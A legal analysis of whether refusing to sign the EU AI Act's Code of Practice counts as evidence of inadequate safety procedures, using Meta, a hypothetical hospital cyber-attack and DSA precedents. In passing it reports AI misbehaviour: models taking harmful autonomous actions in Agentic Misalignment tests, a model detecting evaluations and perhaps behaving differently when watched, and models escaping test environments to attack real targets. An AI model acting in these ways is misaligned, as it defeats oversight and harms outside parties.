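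It is unclear whether the company must file a report before being asked. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the Commission did not specify a legal basis for expecting information from these companies, except on request. The Commission could answer that Articles 53(4) and 55(2) require them to demonstrate their alternative means of compliance, but those articles set no deadline or format, and the guidelines are not binding. A company that filed nothing but answered every request in full would have a respectable defence. It would lose that defence if it ignored the requests, although a fine for doing so would show only that it had not supplied proof, not that its testing was poor.

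### A gap analysis for outside testing

The Code's measure on outside testing, which calls for adequate access and time, is a useful example because a company could plausibly match it, fall short of it or reject it. The table shows three entries the company in the hospital case might have written for it in its gap analysis.

| What the company does | Comparison with the Code | What it still has to show |
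|---|---|---|
| Two outside laboratories test the model throughout the year, with its safety filters switched off, and may publish their findings | Equivalent | The version they last tested is close enough to the one it released |
| Outside experts get five days with the finished product, with the filters on | Weaker | Its own tests cover what the experts had no time or access to find |
| No outsiders test the model, but an internal team that does not answer to the developers does | Rejected as going beyond the Act | Article 55 does not require outsiders, and the internal tests are state of the art |

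The year-round arrangement deserves full credit because it would give the laboratories more time than most evaluators get. Its weak point is the last few weeks before launch, when the developers may change the model after the laboratories have finished. A good gap analysis entry would list those changes and explain why they did not make the model more dangerous.

The five-day arrangement falls short because experts who can only see the filtered product learn little about what criminals could do once they got around the filters. This doesn't prove that the company broke the Act, since Article 55 may require less than the Code does. But the company has recorded that it knew of a stronger precaution and chose a weaker one. In a negligence claim, the hospital could use that record much as it would use a signatory's broken promise. The company's best answer would be a record from the time that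 justifies its choice, such as evidence that its own team had tested the unfiltered model thoroughly.

A company that rejects outside testing has a decent legal argument. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models using "protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing (trying to make a model misbehave), but does not mention outside testers. Recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, which suggests legislators thought internal testing could sometimes be enough. The Commission could reply that state-of-the-art testing for the most dangerous models now includes outside testers. I think a court could accept either argument, probably depending on how good the company's internal team was. A company that wrote "beyond the scope of the Act" in its gap analysis and had no serious internal testing would lose either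 way.

### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

Meta made a broader version of the same objection when it refused to sign. The objection is sound to a point, because a company cannot break the Act by leaving out something that only the Code requires. The Commission's finding that the Code is adequate doesn't resolve the objection, because the Commission was deciding whether the Code covered Articles 53 and 55, and a code that covered both and required more would also have passed.

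Meta's objection that the Code goes beyond the Act only works for particular measures, and Meta named none. Many of the Code's measures make a vague duty in the Act more precise. For example, Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", whereas the Code sets deadlines in days. A company that reported the attack on the hospital after three days could have missed the Code's two-day deadline without necessarily breaking the Act. If it had taken six weeks, a court could find a breach of Article 55 without relying on the Code.

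It is easier to argue that other measures, such as outside testing, go beyond the Act. The promise to track serious incidents during development may do so, since lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test. The commitment to promote a healthy risk culture is also hard to find in Article 55, though the Commission could argue that a company cannot manage risks well without one.

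It counts in Meta's favour that companies can opt out of whole chapters but not of single measures. A company that sincerely objected to three of the 32 safety measures, and had no equivalent for them, could not honestly sign the chapter. But it would still have to show that it had met the Article 55 duties behind the other 29, since an objection to outside testing, for example, would not excuse a lack of incident reporting.

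The objection does not defeat the hospital's negligence claim either. Courts regularly find that a reasonable company would have taken a precaution that no statute required. If outside testing was cheap, widely used and likely to have caught the problem, the hospital could argue that the company should have done it whether or not the Act required it.

### Does the Code become the benchmark anyway?

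If the Commission has every company outside the Code compare its measures with the Code, officials may come to treat each difference as a defect. The Code would then be compulsory in practice, even though the EU's legislators in July 2026 removed the Commission's power to give it general validity. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* already describes a similar effect from the guidelines, which it calls technically non-binding but "effectively creating a de facto standard for compliance".

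EU courts have dealt with a similar tension over harmonised standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), a builder had used crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under the floors of a Dublin youth centre, and sued after pyrite in the stone swelled and damaged the building. The Court of Justice held that the harmonised standard for this kind of stone was part of EU law, but that it did not bind the Irish court on how or when the builder could prove that the stone failed to meet the contract. The Court also accepted that a manufacturer could prove compliance with the underlying EU requirements by means other than the standard.

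*Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024) shows that companies can be under strong pressure to follow a standard even when it is voluntary. Two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for copies of four standards on toys and nickel release, and the Commission had refused. The Court decided that the public interest in knowing the law outweighed the reasons for secrecy. It reasoned partly that the extra cost and administrative work may make it difficult for businesses to prove compliance in another way, such as by commissioning an expert's report.

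These cases help a company that refused to sign the Code. If other proof is allowed even where there is a harmonised standard, it must be allowed where there is only a code. *James Elliott* also helps claimants, because they do not have to use the official tests either. The hospital's experts could examine the model after the attack with methods that are not in the Code.

In *Public.Resource.Org*, the Court recognised that companies are under pressure to follow harmonised standards even though the standards are voluntary. Companies are also under pressure to follow the Code, but for a different reason. A company that departs from a standard loses a legal presumption, while one that departs from the Code mainly loses the Commission's goodwill and has to explain itself.

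The Code is best used as a list of questions, not as a test a company must pass. The AI Office can reasonably ask why a company has no outside evaluators, and a judge can reasonably take note if the company has no answer. But a case under the Act ultimately depends on whether the company met Article 55. To make this clear, a company could organise its report around the duties in Article 55 and put the comparison with the Code in an annex, since the Commission suggests such a gap analysis only as one example of how to explain compliance.

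### What Meta has published

Meta has published a good deal about its safety procedures, including a first framework in February 2025, before the Code existed. In an early version of the framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached the "critical" risk level if it could not reduce the danger.

The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dates from 7 April 2026, about nine months after the company refused to sign. It changed the response to a critical risk from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The new wording sounds much weaker, but the practical difference may be smaller because Meta still says it will continue only if the risks are acceptable. Another change made the framework stricter by counting a model as high-risk if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, whereas before it had to "uniquely enable" one. Meta listed both changes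 in a public change log, which would make it easier for a court to ask what prompted them.

Meta mentions neither the Code nor the AI Act in its framework, but parts of the framework resemble the Code. Meta promises to review it at least every 12 months, checking whether it is adequate and whether staff have followed it, as signatories do. Meta also names the officials responsible for risk decisions and promises a report on each major release. The Code may have influenced this, or Meta may have been responding to California's law or to what its competitors were doing.

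A gap analysis would also show differences. Meta covers cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. It treats nuclear and radiological risks as an emerging area, explaining that the main obstacle for an attacker is obtaining the materials. It does not include large-scale manipulation, the other risk that signatories must always assess, perhaps because its criteria leave out harms that build up gradually. It promises to involve outside experts only "where appropriate".

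Meta's policy on cyber-attacks is more specific than xAI's. If a model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. Meta provisionally treats a model that does better as high-risk and will not deploy it until it has been through harder tests. The hospital's lawyers could check the test logs against this rule, which they could not do with a promise of "appropriate" safeguards.

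A numerical limit can be loose. Meta gives 50% as an illustrative ceiling on Agentic Misalignment, which tests how often a model takes harmful actions when working on its own. Muse Spark scored 47.7%, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose developers signed the Code, scored 0%, but Google also signed and its Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.4%, so signing does not seem to explain the scores. Meta also said that Muse Spark did not yet have the kind of autonomy in its products that would make the result most worrying.

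The same report shows that Meta did more outside testing than its framework requires. Apollo Research, an independent testing group, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model the group had examined. This awareness is a problem for any safety test because a model might behave better when it knows it is being tested. Meta investigated and found that it affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. Another outside team found a handful of ways around the safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them before launch.

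Meta rated the chemical and biological risk as "high" before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them, and rated the cyber risk as moderate or lower from the start. If Meta were the defendant in the hospital case, it could present all of this as alternative means of compliance. A judge would still need to know how much time and access the outsiders had, which a good gap analysis would explain.

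In August 2026, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester questioned Meta's safeguards after its Muse Spark 1.1 model reached the internet during cyber testing and attacked a real target (Blunt Rochester, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed the full code, had similar incidents, so this one does little to distinguish Meta from companies that signed.

Meta released a more capable model, Muse Wonder, on 12 October. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the launch came without published benchmarks. Under its own framework, Meta should publish a safety report on a release like this "in a timely manner". In a case about Muse Wonder, the court should ask for that report and for the drafts that existed on launch day.

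Much less is known about Meta's dealings with the AI Office. There appears to be no public record of whether it has filed a compliance report or a gap analysis, and the Commission keeps such submissions confidential. Meta did ask for a meeting in April with the European Data Protection Supervisor, which covered data protection and AI (EDPS, 2026). In November it accepted voluntary monitoring and reporting on its Muse agent by Britain's data protection regulator (ICO, *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse*, 2026). That is some evidence that Meta does not refuse all voluntary oversight, but the British scheme covers personal data, not cyber-attacks.

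The question is becoming more pressing because Meta announced the agent's EU launch on 7 December in *Meet Muse* (2026). If the hospital sued Meta, its lawyers should ask for everything Meta had filed on EU SEND. A gap analysis, if there was one, would probably show what Meta's objections to the Code were in practice.

### Companies that have said nothing

A company that neither signed the Code nor published a safety policy has the same duties under the Act as a signatory, but a court starts with much less evidence. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers with published safety policies, including Meta and xAI but not Alibaba, Baidu or DeepSeek. The list may be incomplete, and a company can have careful procedures that it never publishes.

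A company that has never mentioned the Code publicly could still have sent the AI Office a thorough gap analysis in confidence. The hospital's lawyers should therefore ask for the regulatory file before they draw any conclusion from the lack of a public framework. If the company had filed nothing, had no internal framework and had not answered the AI Office's questions, it would have no alternative means of compliance to show.

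A silent company may also be able to argue that it is not the model's provider, which Meta cannot do because it sells its own AI products in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer may not count as the provider if it clearly excludes its model from the EU market. If another firm still builds the model into a product for Europe, that firm may become the provider and have to show compliance, as Orrick explains. A court would have to decide who the provider was before asking why that company had not signed.

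If a company has no public framework, the hospital also has no published limits to compare with the company's conduct. The hospital could ask whether Meta's staff applied the 75% rule, but it might not know that a company without a framework had any rule until the court ordered disclosure. Against such a company, it would have to build its case from the model itself, for example by having experts test whether the model still helps with the kind of attack that shut the hospital down.

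## Has other law treated refusal to join a voluntary code as evidence?

Yes, but in a limited way, and regulators have made little use of it. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It places extra duties on "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and encourages them to join voluntary codes of conduct on problems such as disinformation. The legislators wrote that refusing to join one could count against a platform. If the AI Act had the same rule, the Commission could cite a company's refusal to sign the Code as evidence of a breach, and the hospital's lawyers would probably make the same argument.

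### An unexplained refusal

Recital 104 of the EU's Digital Services Act, in the final text published by the Council of the European Union in 2022, covers platforms that refuse an invitation to take part in a code "without proper explanations". The Commission can take that refusal into account, "where relevant", when it decides whether the platform has broken the law.

This applies only if the Commission invited the platform to take part and the platform refused without a proper explanation. The refusal must also be relevant to the duty in dispute, so staying out of a code on disinformation would not help to show that a platform labels its advertisements badly. Even then, the Commission "could" consider the refusal but does not have to.

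In the next sentence, the legislators wrote that joining a code and carrying it out is not enough to presume compliance. Joining can still help a platform, because the same recital allows the Commission to treat adherence as an appropriate way to reduce risk. Adherence can therefore be evidence for a platform and an unexplained refusal evidence against it, but neither decides the case.

A recital cannot add a duty that the articles leave out, because the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that the preamble to an EU law has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. Article 35 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they create, and lists cooperation through codes as only one possible measure. Article 45 describes the codes as voluntary. It lets the Commission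 invite platforms to help draw one up when a serious risk affects several of them, but sets no penalty for declining. To find that a platform that declined had breached Article 35, the Commission would still have to show that the platform's measures were inadequate.

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act gives a careful platform a respectable reason not to join a code. Very large platforms must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, covering any commitments they have made under a code as well as their legal duties. If the auditors are not fully satisfied, the platform has a month to respond and must justify rejecting any of their recommendations. A platform that stays out of the code has fewer commitments to audit. A company that refused to sign the AI Code could not give this reason, because nobody outside the AI Office audits whether signatories keep their commitments.

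### Twitter leaves the disinformation code

In May 2023, EU officials announced that Twitter was leaving the Code of Practice on Disinformation, which platforms and advertising companies had agreed to strengthen a year earlier. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, accepted that the code was voluntary but warned that Twitter's "actions and compliance with EU law will be scrutinised vigorously and urgently" (Rachel Griffin, *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act*, 2024).

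Recital 104 did not fit these events well. The extra duties for very large platforms did not apply to Twitter until 28 August 2023, and the code did not become an official code under the Digital Services Act until July 2025. Leaving a code is also different from refusing an invitation to join one. The recital better fits February 2025, when all the major platforms except X (formerly Twitter) agreed to make their commitments official, according to Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part of European*. X's absence would still count against it only if the Commission had invited it and X had not properly explained why it stayed out.

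The scrutiny that Jourová promised followed. On 5 September 2023 the Commission sent the company questions about risks to elections and public debate, and in December it opened formal proceedings. But its recorded reason for the September letter was that the company had missed the deadline for its first risk assessment, which it supplied nine days later. A company that misses a legal deadline will attract attention whether or not it has left a code.

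The proceedings led the European Commission to issue the first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million, on 5 December 2025. The Commission found that X's paid "verified" badge deceived users, that its database of advertisements was hard to search, and that X obstructed researchers entitled to public data. None of these is a breach of Article 35, where leaving a disinformation code would matter most. The Commission did not mention the code when it calculated the fine, and it found no aggravating circumstances. It reduced the fine because the law was new and this was the first decision under it.

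The Commission also had a way to steer X back into a code. Under Article 75(2), a platform's plan to fix a breach may include a commitment to join a relevant code, as Griffin points out. The disinformation code was relevant to at least one of the breaches. It contains measures and indicators for databases of political advertising, according to *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface. The Commission demanded an independent audit instead. It accepted X's plan in July 2026, although the board of national regulators had judged the audit arrangements insufficient. The Commission's announcement, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), does not mention any code.

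So the Commission does not appear to have held Twitter's departure against it in any decision so far. It still could, because the investigation where the departure would matter most has not led to a decision. When the Commission fined X, it was still examining how X handled illegal content and information manipulation (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). In January 2026 it widened that investigation to cover the systems that choose which posts users see (European Commission, 2026, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*). If it finds that X did too little about disinformation, it will have to decide whether to cite recital 104.

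### Platforms that dropped some commitments

Other platforms stayed in the disinformation code but promised less. In January 2025, before the code became official, the Commission published the commitments each company was willing to make. Several major platforms had scaled theirs down considerably, according to Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice*. Google (including YouTube) and Microsoft were among those that dropped commitments on fact-checking.

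The companies' main argument was that official status would bring audits and therefore legal risk. Interface does not find this convincing, because a platform that drops a measure must still show that whatever it does instead satisfies the law. The argument explains the companies' motives better than it justifies their procedures. A cautious lawyer might advise a client not to promise something an auditor will check, even if the client intends to do it anyway.

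An audit can mislead a judge because auditors check only the commitments that a platform still has. A platform could drop a hard commitment, meet ten easy ones and receive a clean report. Interface warns that platforms could use such reports to defend their compliance. A judge should therefore ask for the list of dropped commitments along with the audit.

When the European Commission endorsed the code in February 2025, it wrote that "full adherence" may count as an appropriate way to reduce risk, and called the code a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for compliance. It did not say the same about partial adherence. This is stricter than its approach to the AI Code, where a provider that leaves out one chapter keeps the benefits of the others.

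A company can still have an innocent reason for dropping a commitment. The disinformation code contains many separate commitments, and Griffin notes that not all of them apply to every signatory. For example, a commitment about private messages has little relevance to a search engine.

Even so, a dropped commitment can be better evidence than xAI's missing chapters or Meta's refusal, because it is specific. If the dispute is about false health claims that fact-checkers would probably have caught, the court can see that the platform considered fact-checking and decided not to promise it. The court would still need to know why the platform made that decision. Interface suggests that some platforms withdrew to please the US administration, and a company that drops a promise for political reasons may still think the measure works well.

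It is too early to tell whether dropping commitments has made the platforms' procedures worse. Signatories published their first reports under the official code only in March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026).

### Are these codes really voluntary?

Griffin, a legal researcher at Sciences Po, argues that the codes are voluntary in name only for the largest platforms, and she calls legislators' insistence that they are voluntary "paradoxical and arguably disingenuous". Article 35 is so vague that a platform can hardly know whether it has done enough, and following a code is perhaps the simplest way to show that it has. If a platform refuses to join without a good explanation, the Commission may treat the refusal as a sign of a breach. If it joins and then falls short, the auditors will report it. The Commission also helps shape the codes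 and later decides whether following them is enough. Griffin worries that companies could be fined for departing from rules that no legislature wrote.

Interface agrees with much of this and accepts that the codes can be binding in practice. But it concludes that refusing to take part "does not necessarily imply noncompliance". A platform that stays out must explain clearly how else it will meet its legal duties, and risks investigation and fines if it cannot.

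The two positions are compatible, because a company can be under heavy pressure to join a code and still comply with the law after refusing. Griffin's argument is mainly about the pressure, while a court in the hospital case would have to decide about compliance. Her argument would even help a refuser somewhat, because if the pressure to join is that strong, a signature may show only that the company gave in to it.

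Events since 2024 also suggest that the pressure is weaker than Griffin expected, and that the codes are less compulsory in practice than the legal texts imply. X has stayed out of the disinformation code for more than three years and other large platforms have dropped commitments, but there is no published finding that this broke Article 35. Interface noted in November 2025 that Jourová's warning had not yet had any consequences, partly because nobody had audited the codes and the platforms' reports were unclear. The first audits could change this.

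### The AI Act's silence

The AI Act has no equivalent of the sentence on refusal in recital 104 of the Digital Services Act. Article 56(7) lets the AI Office invite providers to adhere to a code, as it did in July 2025, but attaches no consequence to declining. In recital 117, the legislators accepted that some providers would "choose not to rely on" codes or standards and would prove compliance by alternative adequate means.

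Meta's lawyers would argue that the omission was deliberate. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022 and the AI Act less than two years later, so legislators could have copied the earlier law's sentence about refusal. They again added no such sentence when they amended the rules on codes of practice in July 2026, and they removed the Commission's power to give codes general validity. Interface had called the AI Code "semi-binding" in 2025 partly because the Commission might later make it binding, but that reason no longer applies.

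The Commission's lawyers would answer that they don't need a sentence like the one in the Digital Services Act. In competition cases, EU courts weigh evidence freely and ask mainly whether it is reliable, and they would probably do the same under the AI Act. The Digital Services Act sentence is only part of a recital, so it did not create a new power. On this view, it spelled out in 2022 what a regulator could already do, and leaving it out of the AI Act did not change that.

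The Commission has the better argument that a court may consider a refusal. Nothing in the AI Act makes such evidence inadmissible, and a rule that judges must ignore a relevant fact would normally have to be stated clearly. But Meta has the better argument on how much weight a refusal should carry. The legislators expressly allowed companies to prove compliance without the Code, so a court should not treat the use of that option as a sign of guilt. If a company chooses that route and then fails to prove compliance, that failure counts against it far more than its refusal to sign.

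Recital 104 is still useful to a judge in an AI case because it directs attention to the company's explanation. If a court applied its test to Meta, Kaplan's reasons for refusing would not be enough by Interface's standard, because they were general complaints and he did not describe what Meta would do instead. A detailed report to the AI Office would be enough, and Meta may have sent one in confidence. A company that had ignored the AI Office's invitation and never explained how it complied would be in the weakest position. Even then, the court would have to ask whether the company's silence was related to the failure that led to the attack on the hospital.

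The two laws also differ on how fines are set. The Digital Services Act lists the nature, gravity, duration and recurrence of the breach as factors and does not mention codes, while the AI Act requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under a code into account. The EU has therefore been more explicit about the risk of refusing in the Digital Services Act and about the possible benefit of signing in the AI Act.

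### British newspapers and the price of staying outside

Britain tried a much harsher approach with its newspapers. In 2011 the public learned that the *News of the World* had hacked a murdered schoolgirl's phone, and the government asked Lord Justice Leveson to investigate the press. In 2012 he recommended that publishers set up an independent regulator, which would offer cheap arbitration to people with legal complaints against publishers. Joining would be voluntary, so Parliament used the Crime and Courts Act 2013 to create two incentives to join.

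The first was about legal costs. The loser of an English lawsuit normally pays most of the winner's costs. Under section 40, a publisher that could reasonably have joined an approved regulator but had not would usually have had to pay the claimant's costs even if it won. The court could make a different order if arbitration could not have resolved the dispute, or if a different order was "just and equitable".

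Leveson thought it fair that publishers who refused to join should bear the expense of a lawsuit, because their refusal had denied the claimant cheap arbitration. His reasoning did not depend on whether publishers outside the system were less accurate, and the rule did not require the judge to infer anything from the refusal about the story in dispute.

The second incentive concerned exemplary damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the claimant. Under section 34, a court generally cannot award them against a publisher that belongs to an approved regulator. It can award them against other publishers, but only after finding them liable and deciding that they showed a deliberate or reckless disregard "of an outrageous nature" for the claimant's rights. Section 35 then requires the court to consider whether the publisher could have joined a regulator and, if so, why it didn't.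 The court must also consider whether the publisher had satisfactory internal compliance procedures and followed them in that case.

Section 35 is the nearest thing in British law to recital 104, since both make the reasons for refusing matter. The Commission could use an unexplained refusal to help decide whether a platform broke the law, but a British judge considers a publisher's reasons only after a wrong has been proved, when deciding whether to award exemplary damages. Section 35 also lists the publisher's internal procedures as a factor, so a newspaper with a good reason for staying out and a thorough system for checking stories would have a strong case against such damages.

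The press objected strongly, above all to the costs rule. Newspapers argued that it would punish them for printing the truth, because a wealthy person could bring a hopeless claim and leave them to pay the legal costs. They feared that editors, especially at small local papers, would drop investigations to avoid the risk. Many publishers also objected on principle to letting a panel created by Royal Charter decide which regulators qualified, which they saw as state control of the press.

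Most national newspapers joined the industry's own regulator, the Independent Press Standards Organisation, which never applied for approval. The *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* handled complaints themselves. The only regulator to win approval was Impress, in 2016. Much of its money came from a family charity of Max Mosley, who had successfully sued the *News of the World* over his privacy. This funding made the large newspapers even less willing to join.

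Section 40 could not take effect until a minister issued an order, and no minister ever issued one. The government consulted the public in 2016 and 2017, and announced in March 2018 that it would not bring the section into force and would seek to repeal it. Parliament repealed it in the Media Act 2024. The repeal left in place the rules on exemplary damages, which had taken effect in 2015.

The costs rule would have been a poor way to tell careful newspapers from careless ones, because almost every large publisher, including some with high standards, stayed outside the approved system. The rule would have treated a paper that checked every fact and one that hacked phones alike.

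Its reasoning applies only partly to AI. The Code does not offer cheap arbitration, so a company that refuses to sign does not deprive the hospital of it. A refusal might make the lawsuit more expensive if the company had kept no records and the hospital's experts had to reconstruct its tests. English judges can already consider a party's conduct, mainly in the dispute itself, when they decide who pays the costs. If they ordered the company to pay for that extra work, the reason would be the missing records, and a signatory that had kept none could face the same order.

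AI companies could repeat the newspapers' complaint that a penalty for refusing makes a voluntary scheme compulsory. Their complaint would be weaker, because the press was also defending its freedom to publish, and AI developers have no comparable right to release a model without testing it. But it would still have some force against a penalty that applies even when the company's own tests were as good as those the Code requires.

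## Does refusing to sign make inadequate procedures more likely?

The AI Act leaves a judge free to consider a company's refusal to sign, but how strongly a refusal suggests inadequate procedures is a question of fact. It depends on how much more often companies with poor safety procedures refuse to sign than companies with good ones do.

### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio. Here, that is the probability that a company would refuse to sign if its procedures were inadequate, divided by the probability that it would refuse if they were adequate. A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the procedures were inadequate, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the refusal is not evidence either way.

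Suppose a judge who doesn't know whether a company signed thinks there is a 40% chance that its procedures were inadequate. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Of 100 such companies, 40 would have inadequate procedures and 60 adequate ones. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second refuse to sign, companies with inadequate procedures are 1.5 times as likely to refuse. Twelve companies from each group would then refuse, so the chance that a refuser's procedures are inadequate is 50%.

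Suppose instead that 40% of the inadequate companies refuse and 10% of the adequate ones do, a ratio of 4. Then 16 inadequate companies and 6 adequate ones refuse, so the chance that a company that refuses is inadequate is 16 in 22, or about 73%. A quicker method is to turn the starting estimate into odds and multiply by the ratio. A 40% chance is odds of 2 to 3, and multiplying by 4 gives 8 to 3, or about 73%.

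In an English or American civil case, the hospital would fall just short of proving the point with a ratio of 1.5 and would prove it comfortably with a ratio of 4. The result also depends on the judge's starting estimate. The table compares a refusal with direct evidence that the company skipped its cyber-attack evaluation before release, assuming that half of all inadequate companies would skip it but only 2% of adequate ones would, a ratio of 25.

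| Starting estimate that procedures were inadequate | After a refusal, ratio 1.5 | After a refusal, ratio 4 | After a skipped evaluation, ratio 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 50% | 86% |
| 40% | 50% | 73% | 94% |
| 60% | 69% | 86% | 97% |

A refusal adds little once the judge has direct evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5, it would raise the estimated probability that the procedures were inadequate from 94% to 96% if the judge already knew about the skipped evaluation, or from 10% to 14% if test logs had lowered the estimate. Even these shifts are probably too large, because they treat the refusal as independent of the other evidence. If the company refused because it planned to skip the tests, the judge would be counting the same fact twice.

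Direct evidence can also outweigh a signature. OpenAI signed the whole Code. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a September 2026 *New York Times* report that the company had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the models broke into Hugging Face. In a lawsuit over that break-in, the emails behind the report would matter far more than OpenAI's signature.

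A refusal can be stronger evidence than a signature, because refusing is rarer. In the first example, 70% of companies with inadequate procedures sign, as do 80% of those with adequate ones. The judge initially estimates a 40% chance that a company's procedures are inadequate. A signature lowers that estimate only to 37%, while a refusal raises it to 50%. A judge can therefore give some weight to a refusal even when giving almost none to a signature.

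### The case for the inference

The hospital's best argument is that signing demands more of a company with inadequate procedures. A company that already tests its models thoroughly, brings in outside evaluators and writes up the results would have little to change if it signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they had much of this in place before the Code existed. In return, a signatory gets fewer questions from the AI Office and some credit if the Commission fines it. A company without such procedures would have to build them or make promises to a regulator that it expected to break. One would therefore expect deficient companies to be more common among those that don't sign.

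Economists make a similar argument about sellers who can prove the quality of their goods, though it applies less well to the Code. The best seller discloses, buyers assume that the rest are worse, and the next best then has a reason to disclose too, until only the worst sellers keep quiet. By 31 July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all said they would sign, so Meta must have known how its absence would look. But the argument requires that bad sellers cannot fake the disclosure, and any company can sign the Code, whatever its tests are like. Because a signature does not prove quality, refusing to sign is weaker evidence of inadequate procedures than the theory suggests.

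The hospital has a further argument specific to Meta, which could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did. Objections to the copyright chapter therefore cannot explain its whole refusal. The hospital's lawyers could describe the evidence more narrowly, as a decision not to make the safety promises when Meta was free to make only those. That decision has fewer innocent explanations than refusing the whole code, so its likelihood ratio is probably higher.

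Meta might answer that it announced its refusal only a day after the Commission confirmed that companies could sign one chapter. That was a fair excuse in July 2025, but Meta has had more than 16 months since then to sign one. A better answer is that Meta objected to the Code as a whole, and so declined even a chapter it could accept.

### Why a careful company might refuse

The invented ratios can be derived from assumptions about why companies refuse. Suppose innocent reasons lead 20% of all companies to refuse, whether or not their procedures are adequate, and fear of failing the Code's measures leads another 10% of those with inadequate procedures to refuse. Companies with inadequate procedures then refuse 1.5 times as often as the others (30% against 20%). If innocent reasons account for only 5% and fear for another 15% of those with inadequate procedures, the ratio is 4. Innocent reasons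 for refusing therefore weaken the inference without disproving it, and the more common they are, the more they weaken it.

Legal exposure is a common reason for refusing to sign. A signatory gives its opponents a list of loosely worded promises to check, which could worry even a careful company. Meta had particular reason to worry because the Commission had fined it €200 million in April 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms. But a company has more to fear from a list of promises if it expects to break them, so legal caution is not a purely innocent reason.

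A company that publishes its models' weights has another reason not to sign. Meta's flagship model in mid-2025 was Llama 4, which anyone could download (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall it, see most of what they do with it, or stop them from removing its safeguards. Promises about monitoring and incident reporting are much easier to keep if the model runs only on the company's own servers. IBM also publishes weights and did sign, but the safety chapter may not apply to its models. The hospital could still argue that Meta's procedures were inadequate because they could not keep criminals from removing the safeguards.

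Objections to the Code's wording could even push the ratio below 1. A conscientious company might refuse to promise "state-of-the-art" safeguards because it takes the words literally, while a careless one signs without reading them closely. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

A company may also refuse to sign for political reasons. The US administration attacked the Code, some European companies criticised the rules, and Meta publicly sided with those companies. A company that refuses for such reasons could have excellent or terrible tests.

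The hospital would answer all four reasons by pointing to Google. The Commission had imposed far larger fines on Google than on Meta, and Google was under the same pressure from Washington. It also complained publicly about copyright and trade secrets, but it signed every chapter. If these reasons did not stop Google from signing, perhaps Meta had another one. The comparison is fair, but it covers only two companies, and executives with equally good safety teams can disagree about how to deal with a regulator.

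### What the safety ratings add

If refusing to sign makes inadequate procedures more likely, companies that signed should have better procedures than those that did not. Two groups have rated several of these companies.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded the developers in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, using 37 indicators. Each expert graded the areas they knew about, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades in each area and then averaged the six area scores.

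*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Each framework could score up to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which were adapted from industries like aviation and nuclear power.

| Company | Choice about the Code | Institute's overall score | Institute's grade for risk assessment | SaferAI's score |
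|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed in full | 2.66 | C+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | Signed in full | 2.28 | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Signed in full | 2.01 | C+ | 20% |
| Mistral | Signed in full | 0.33 | F | No framework |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 0.65 | D- | 16% |
| Meta | Refused | 1.32 | D+ | 21% |
| Z.ai | Silent | 0.88 | F | No framework |
| Alibaba | Silent | 0.87 | F | No framework |
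| DeepSeek | Silent | 0.47 | F | No framework |

On the institute's scores, the four full signatories average 1.82, Meta scores 1.32, and the three silent Chinese companies average 0.74. These averages seem to give the hospital modest support, but individual scores vary widely. Mistral signed everything and came last, while Meta scored twice as high as xAI, which signed the safety chapter.

The comparison is also partly circular, because the institute counts signing the Code as one of ten indicators in its information-sharing area. If the experts weighted those ten equally, signing would add at most 0.07 points to the overall score, far less than the half-point gap between Meta and the signatories' average. But the experts chose their own weights, so the effect could be larger. The institute also reports that companies without a safety framework got some credit for safety frameworks just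 for having signed relevant commitments. It gave the experts a summary of the Code's provisions too, which may have helped companies whose paperwork follows the Code.

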